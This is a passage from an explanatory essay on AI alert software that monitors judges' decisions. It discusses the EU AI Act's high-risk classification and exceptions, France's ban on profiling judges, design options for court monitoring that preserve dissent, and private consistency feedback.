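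The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret the exception narrowly. A human must complete every step of the assessment before the software can compare the result with earlier decisions. The software can't infer criteria from those decisions and propose a new result. It must also explain any discrepancy, not just flag it, and the reviewer must consider the evidence behind the original decision. The law firm Osborne Clarke's briefing *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exceptions could be narrower than many suppliers expect.

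The European Commission published draft guidelines on the AI Act in May 2026, and its help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, invited comments until 23 July. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### Would a court's alerts qualify?

The Act applies only to AI systems, which infer from their input how to produce predictions, recommendations or other outputs. The European Commission notes that not every software application meets this definition. A spreadsheet that ranks judges by grant rate probably doesn't, so an agency could run something like the Bellmon Review without the Act applying.

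If the software is an AI system, two entries on the list may be relevant. One covers systems that help a judicial authority interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. The Commission's draft says this entry is not intended to cover the bodies that manage courts. A court president who receives alerts about other judges may be acting as a manager, so the other entry, which covers systems that monitor or evaluate people at work, could apply instead. That depends on whether judges count as being in a work-related relationship. The Court of Justice has treated some judges as workers under other EU employment laws.

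Suppose a judge drafts a 10-month sentence for a burglar and the software predicts 24 months. If the software sends an alert before the judge issues the sentence, as the Jiangsu platform does, it would probably not qualify for the exception. The judge may not have completed the assessment yet, and a predicted sentence looks a lot like a proposed new result. The draft guidelines do exempt software that checks a draft judgment for factual questions the judge forgot to address, but that software falls under a separate condition, for improving completed work, and it doesn't suggest how to answer the questions.

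A more cautious design would run the tool only after the judge had issued the sentence. It could then report that 95% of sentences in comparable burglaries were longer, list those cases and explain how they differed. A reviewer would read the whole file. This tool would have a better chance of qualifying, but changing a sentence after it has been issued usually takes an appeal, so the tool would be more useful for studying patterns than for correcting individual decisions.

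The ban on profiling also limits what an exempt tool can do. In one of the Commission's examples, software checks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics. This counts as profiling, so the exception doesn't apply. Software can qualify for the exception if it audits anonymized past hiring decisions, or if it checks officials' completed eligibility decisions and doesn't evaluate staff, for instance in annual appraisals.

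By this logic, software that tracks a named judge's whole record would be high-risk. That is sensible, because such software is especially good at finding consistent dissenters. But the same logic makes the teacher example puzzling, since looking for anomalies in one teacher's marks is hard to distinguish from evaluating that teacher's work.

#### Weak points in enforcement

The supplier decides whether its own software qualifies, based on the software's intended purpose. It must document its reasoning and register the system in an EU database. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, kept both duties but simplified the registration. Authorities can ask for the supplier's reasoning and impose penalties if it misclassified the software to avoid the rules. A court that buys an exempt tool and uses it for appraisals may take on the supplier's duties, because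 it has changed the tool's purpose.

Even a high-risk system is usually legal. A European court could require judges to justify departures from its output and still comply with the AI Act, although other laws on judicial independence might well prevent this. Under the Commission's draft, a supplier can't make a system low-risk merely by requiring human involvement. Chinese courts have used alerts despite a rule that AI only assists.

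The high-risk rules for these uses were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026, but the amending regulation, which came into force on 27 July, postponed them. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), another law firm's summary, calls this the regulation's most consequential change. The new date is 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The Commission's draft also mentions a deadline of 2 August 2030 for public authorities' older systems. It will therefore take some time to learn whether the exception protects judges or mainly reduces suppliers' paperwork.

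### France's ban on profiling judges

The French law restricts comparing judges, with or without AI. In 2016 France decided to make court decisions freely available online. The same year Michaël Benesty, a tax lawyer, published an analysis of how often individual administrative judges rejected appeals against deportation orders. Rejection rates varied widely, and many judges objected to the analysis.

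Article 33 of the justice reform law of 23 March 2019 forbids anyone to reuse the identity data of judges and court clerks with the purpose or effect of evaluating, analysing, comparing or predicting their real or supposed professional practices. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €300,000, the same as for existing offences involving personal data.

France's Constitutional Council upheld the ban before it took effect. It accepted that profiling could expose judges to pressure and encourage litigants to choose their court strategically. Both concerns are reasonable. If one judge grants 60% of a type of claim and another grants 20%, a lawyer has good reason to try to get the first. A newspaper could also use the figures to campaign against either judge without checking whether they had heard similar cases.

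The ban also blocks research that could reveal unfair treatment. The legal scholars Malcolm Langford and Mikael Rask Madsen criticized it in their 2019 piece *France Criminalises Research on Judges*. Researchers would probably break the law if they used the names in published French decisions to produce figures for each judge, as TRAC does for US immigration judges, or to compare judges, as Auerbach and Sobel did for asylum judges. Without such comparisons, outsiders might never notice a judge who rejects every applicant from one country.

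Outside scrutiny can also improve decisions. In 2007 newspapers reported that a study by Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers had found that professional basketball referees in the US called relatively more fouls on players of another race. Price, Wolfers and Devin Pope later found that the bias had persisted until the press coverage and then disappeared. They thought the referees had most likely become aware of their bias and changed how they made decisions. Judges might respond less readily than the referees did, but the French ban makes their response much harder to study.

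The ban may not protect judges from the people with the most power over them. It concerns the reuse of published decisions, so a ministry or court president might still be able to compare judges using internal records. If so, the ban would withhold information from outside researchers but not from the superiors who recommend promotions, whom a dissenting judge usually has more reason to fear. Large law firms would also keep an advantage, since lawyers who regularly appear before a judge learn how lenient the judge is without a database.

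A narrower rule could give researchers codes instead of names, so they could follow "judge 17" across cases and publish how much judges differ. Researchers could still detect discrimination, and newspapers would find it harder to target individual judges. This would work in a court with 60 judges but not in one with three, where local lawyers could identify judge 2. The rule would also need a separate procedure for investigating a judge whose record suggested serious bias.

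### Comparing ways to design monitoring

A court has several ways to catch mistakes without suppressing dissent. They apply at different stages between the AI flagging a decision and the permanent loss of dissent, and most have had little testing.

| Design | Link it mainly affects | Experience so far |
|---|---|---|
| Show the flag only to the judge | Conformity | US disability judges have had a private comparison tool, but its effect is unknown |
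| Keep flags out of decisions on pay, promotion and tenure | Conformity | Proposed, with no direct test |
| Count errors instead of outcomes | Flagging | Used for US disability judges, without a controlled test |
| Review random samples | Flagging and conformity | Used for US disability judges, without a controlled test |
| Review harsh and lenient decisions equally | Conformity in one direction | Some US reviews have covered both, but nobody has isolated the effect |
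| Record reasoned disagreement | Loss of dissent | US sentencing forms come close, but there is no test with AI alerts |
| Let outsiders review the norm | Recalculation and permanence | Familiar from sentencing commissions, but untested for court alerts |
| Use aggregate data to revise rules | Permanence | Used in US federal sentencing |

#### Who sees the flag

If only the judge sees an alert, he or she can correct a slip without having to defend a deliberate choice. The Commission's draft guidelines make a similar distinction for workplace software. A system that helps workers avoid mistakes isn't high-risk if it alerts only the worker and isn't designed to pressure them into working harder.

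One drawback is that a corrupt or careless judge can ignore the alert. Courts could reduce this risk by sending different alerts to different people. If two courts have ordered the same compensation, both judges and their clerks need to know. Signs of bribery could go to an independent investigator. An alert that only flags an unusually short sentence could stay with the judge.

#### Pay, promotion and tenure

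A court could promise never to use flags in appraisals or disciplinary cases. In the earlier model, if the promise lowered the pressure to conform from λ = 4 to λ = 1, judges would keep half of their intended departure from the norm instead of a fifth. However, the court couldn't use a suspicious pattern directly against a biased judge. It would need separate evidence, such as a review of the judge's decisions by people who hadn't seen the statistics.

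The judge also has to believe the promise. The 2025 memo on US immigration judges recommended careful comparisons but stressed that the attorney general could still remove judges. Job security does not remove all the pressure either. Federal judges have life tenure, yet they departed less from sentencing guidelines after Congress tightened the law and the reporting rules.

#### Errors instead of outcomes

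A judge who allows 90% of claims may be right in every case, so a high allowance rate doesn't prove that the judge is making errors. Counting errors addresses this problem, which is presumably one reason the Bellmon Review moved from outcome rates to error rates and then to random samples. But someone has to read the decisions to find the errors, and if each review takes an hour, a sample of 100 takes 100 hours per judge.

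Even that sample gives only a rough estimate. If a judge makes errors in 10% of decisions, the sample will usually show an error rate between 4% and 16%. That is precise enough to find common mistakes across an agency but not to rank its judges. The estimate also depends on what the reviewers count as an error, and federal courts often disagreed with the reviewers in the disability cases.

#### Random samples

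When review targets unusual decisions, a judge can avoid it by ruling closer to the norm. This doesn't work if a computer picks decisions at random. Random samples also include ordinary-looking decisions, which may be wrong because the judge followed the norm without thinking.

Random review, however, finds fewer errors than targeted review of flagged decisions. Suppose, in a hypothetical case, that 10% of all decisions contain a serious error, compared with 30% of flagged ones. Reviewing 1,000 decisions would then find 100 errors if they were chosen at random and 300 if they were flagged. The people affected by the additional 200 errors might reasonably prefer targeted review.

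A court could mix flagged files with randomly chosen ones and hide from reviewers which were which. Reviewers could then judge an unusual decision without assuming it was wrong. If they found errors equally often in both groups, the court would know that its flags didn't help find errors. This would cost little more than ordinary review, and I think it is one of the better options. The hospital studies didn't test it, since their reviewers saw only flagged decisions.

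#### Harsh and lenient decisions

If a court reviews only lenient sentences, judges can avoid review by sentencing more harshly. Reviewing lenient and harsh sentences equally removes this incentive. In the earlier example with a norm of 36 months, one judge favoured 18 months and another 54. Unequal pressure raised their average sentence to 39 months. With equal pressure of λ = 1, they would give 27 and 45 months, so the average would stay at 36.

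The judges' sentences would still become more alike, so equal review protects the average sentence better than it protects dissent. It also takes more work, some of which may duplicate appeals, since defendants already challenge many harsh sentences. Equal thresholds may not be enough, because newspapers may still pay more attention to lenient mistakes.

#### A place to record disagreement

Alert software could give the judge a separate option for reasoned disagreement. The judge might write that the usual sentence gives too little weight to a burglar's children, and the alert would close without a superior's approval. This would help the court distinguish dissent from mistakes and from departures explained by unusual facts.

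In the earlier example, 18 of about 67 flags fall on principled dissent. If 12 of the dissenters used the new option, along with five judges who just wanted to get rid of the alert, about 71% of the recorded disagreements would be real dissent, compared with 27% of all flags. The court could then read a sample of the explanations to discourage misuse.

The same record would help a government identify disobedient judges. Counting the reasons without storing names would reduce this danger, but it would also make it harder for the court to check whether a judge applied a reason consistently. A court might keep the names if it trusts its government, but otherwise it should probably accept less precise data.

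#### Who reviews the norm

A norm that nobody reviews can preserve old decisions for decades. It could instead expire after a fixed period, such as three years, unless a panel reviewed and renewed it. The panel should include people who did not set the norm, such as defence lawyers, researchers and judges from other regions. These members might still share the majority's blind spots, and a government could fill the panel with its supporters, so how members are appointed would matter as much as how often they review the norm.

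The panel would also need evidence of how judges would sentence without alerts. The court could switch alerts off for a random tenth of cases and calculate the norm from those cases alone. In the theft example, where judges favour 18 months but the norm is 36, the norm would then fall to 32.4 months after a year, even at λ = 4. That is as fast as it would fall without any pressure. With alerts on every case, it would fall only to 35.3 months.

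Exempting randomly chosen cases from alerts would work only if judges knew which cases were exempt, because otherwise they would still expect an alert. But then some thieves would get 18 months while others got about 32 for the same crime, by chance. The Pittsburgh hospital trial also withholds some alerts at random. A short experiment of this kind might be easier to defend in court than a permanent one.

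#### Using departures to revise rules

Departures can also be evidence about whether a rule should change. The main precedent is federal sentencing, where the Sentencing Commission treats departures as feedback on its guidelines. A court with alert software could publish the reasons for departures without naming judges. If judges cited dependent children in 40 of 60 departures in burglary cases, legislators could decide whether the rule should take children into account.

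This kind of analysis needs far less information about individual judges than supervision does. It also fits the EU exception fairly well if the data are anonymous and the decisions are already complete. The risk is that legislators will respond by banning the departures, as Congress banned some in 2003. A ban may disappoint the judges, but at least it is made openly and a later legislature can reverse it.

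### Private feedback about a judge's own inconsistencies

The economist Daniel L. Chen has proposed a use of AI that does not require a common norm. Software would learn how a particular judge usually decides and point out when the judge seemed inconsistent. *A Better Way to Onboard AI* (2020), by Boris Babic, Chen and colleagues, describes a version for decision-makers in general that flags a choice that conflicts with the user's own past decisions.

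Chen's research suggests that judges make errors worth correcting. Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue found in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016) that US asylum judges were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to deny a claim if they had just granted one. The previous applicant's case has no bearing on whether the next applicant deserves asylum. The judges may have felt that several grants in a row were unlikely, as a gambler expects tails after a run of heads. No judge would defend this as a principle, so correcting it would not suppress legitimate dissent.

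In *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* (2017), Chen and other colleagues also found that a model could predict outcomes with about 80% accuracy when a case opened, using only the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality. The most predictable judges tended to hold fewer hearings, which may mean some had made up their minds too early. But a judge might also be predictable because they have a clear and correct view of conditions in a certain country. Private feedback could prompt the judge to ask which explanation was right, without a superior assuming the worse one.

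The earlier example of a court split between 18 and 36 months for theft shows how much consistency this approach could achieve. The standard deviation of all the court's sentences is about 12 months. If private feedback halved each judge's own variation from 8 months to 4, the court's standard deviation would fall to 9.8 months and both views of punishment would remain. If alerts also pulled every judge halfway towards a common norm of 27 months, it would fall to 6 months, but the judges' settled standards would be only 9 months apart instead of 18.

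Private feedback therefore can't keep two thieves from getting different sentences because they have different judges. It also won't reveal a prejudice that a judge applies consistently, and it may discourage judges from changing their minds. A judge who has long given 36-month sentences and now thinks 18 months is enough would get an alert, although it is easier to dismiss because no one else sees it. After a few months the software should learn the new standard.

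There is very little evidence on whether such feedback works in courts. Chen's studies show that judges are inconsistent, but not that telling them about it helps. The disability judges' comparison tool doesn't settle the question, because nobody could isolate its effect. The basketball study is encouraging, but the referees learned about their bias through national news coverage, and private feedback may be easier to ignore.

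A court could test the idea by giving feedback to a random half of its judges and measuring whether each judge became more consistent and whether the differences between judges' settled standards survived. Judges would need to know that their superiors could not obtain the individual results. The safest arrangement would be to keep those results on the judge's own device and give researchers only group averages, since anyone who later wanted to remove a judge would be tempted to use a database of every judge's inconsistencies as evidence.
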